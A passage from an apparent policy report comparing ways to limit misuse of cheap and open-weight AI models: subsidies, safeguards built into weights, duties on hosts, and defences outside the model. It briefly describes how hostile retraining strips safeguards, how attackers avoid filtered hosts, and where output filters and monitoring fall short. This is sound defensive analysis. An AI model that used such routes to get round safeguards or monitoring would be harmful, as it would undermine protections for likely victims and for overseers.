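| Safeguards that survive download | Helps wherever the model runs | Raises the cost of misuse, unless another model lacks them | Model developers |
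| Duties on hosts | Strong for hosted use | Some effect, mainly for models too large to run privately | Hosts, then their customers |
| Defences outside the model | Depends on clinics, schools and helplines | Works whichever model the attacker uses | Governments and likely victims |

The simplest way to reach ordinary users is to make protected models cheaper. In the first illustration, moving ten harmful requests from other models to protected ones stops six more of them. Closed developers have already cut prices at the cheap end of the market far enough to compete with open-weight models, so subsidies would matter more for stronger models.

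A developer might keep part of a subsidy for itself, or raise its fee so much that customers end up worse off. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a hypothetical developer that keeps its fee low at first so that a firm builds experience with its model and stays. A subsidy increases the firm's use of the model, which can make a high fee more profitable than the low one. For example, if the government pays $1 of a $5 fee and the developer then raises the fee to $6.50, the firm pays $5.50 instead of the original $5. Under other conditions in the paper's analysis, a small subsidy benefits everyone. Competition from other sellers may also limit fee increases. A government could reduce the risk by letting firms spend the subsidy on any service that meets its safety standard.

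Gomes argues that countries that use low-priced APIs to make up for a shortage of hardware come to rely on a foreign platform, which still handles their data. The Nairobi firm would get better safeguards, but the rules about what it may ask the model would come from abroad.

Safeguards that still work after a model is downloaded avoid much of this. If a developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data, the protection works offline and users pay no extra fee for it. Developers are also looking for training methods that make a model harder to alter, but Casper warns that current defences fail after a few dozen steps of hostile retraining. Casper and colleagues list problems with filtering training data at scale, including its cost, its errors and the number of languages on the internet. If a filter missed harmful text in Amharic, that knowledge would remain in the model for all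 its users.

Developers, most of whom are in China or the United States, decide which knowledge to remove from their models, and users in Kenya have little say. European law offers limited help against retraining that removes a model's safeguards. A person who modifies a model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses enough computing power to reach a set threshold, and removing safeguards takes less than that.

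Duties on hosts would cover models that are already public. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI use as it happens, and finds that 15 build on technology already in commercial use. These include tracing requests to an account, limiting how many requests a customer can make, filtering answers and shutting down a customer's deployment. A law could require hosts to keep some of these on for every customer, instead of letting customers choose.

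Ansari's evidence comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, so it doesn't show that a small host could do the same. The measures also depend on a cooperative host. Ansari rates output filtering as adequate in only 2 of 12 combinations of adversary type and capability, and finds no measure adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Attackers could use a host in a country without such duties, or run a smaller model on their own machine.

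Filtering would also take away much of the cheapest hosts' price advantage. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a multilingual filter built on a model with about 4 billion weights. DeepSeek's V4 Flash uses 13 billion weights for each token, so checking a token with the filter might take about 31 percent as much computation as reading it with V4 Flash. The Nairobi firm pays Doubleword $324 a month for 3 billion input tokens and 300 million output tokens. If the host checked every token and charged in proportion to the computation, the filter would add about $91, bringing the total to $415, only slightly below the $450 that GPT-6 Luna would cost. A host could save money by checking only some of the text, but it would miss more harmful text.

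The same filter accepts a written policy for each customer. The Nairobi firm could state in its policy that its documents describe crimes, which might stop the filter from blocking summaries of criminal cases. The firm would then have one less reason to leave a filtered host, provided the filter works well enough in its clients' languages.

Privacy is harder to protect. A lawyer may have a duty to keep clients' papers confidential, and a host that stores them for safety reviews adds another place they could leak from. Identity checks could also shut out small firms that lack documents a foreign host recognises. *RouteScan* (2026) proposes a partial answer to the privacy problem for mixture-of-experts models. The host gives an auditor combined data about activity on its chips, and the auditor looks for patterns associated with harmful use without seeing prompts or answers. The method relies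 on the host to report honestly, and it doesn't provide the evidence needed to investigate a particular customer.

Limiting the strictest duties to the largest models would reduce these drawbacks. Few customers can run such models privately, so the duties would be harder to avoid, and a host that sells a small translation model wouldn't need to check everyone's identity. The limit would have to depend partly on tests of what a model can do, because small models keep improving.

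Defences outside the model work even when every other safeguard fails. A software update closes a security hole whether the attacker used Claude, a private copy of DeepSeek or no AI at all. A company that makes synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, and a bank can delay an unusual transfer until staff reach the customer by phone. An affordable clinic may prevent more accidental harm than a filter on medical questions.

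These defences are slow to build, and the people at risk bear much of the cost. A rural hospital may run old software because it can't afford to replace the equipment that depends on it. Open-weight models could help local programmers find and repair weaknesses in such software, which is one reason Commey doesn't treat restricting access as automatically safer. In Commey's simulations, publishing weights with safeguards gave the best result in 44 percent of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and keeping the model under the developer's control did so in 18 percent. With a wider range of assumptions, the two were almost equal, at 33 and 32 percent.
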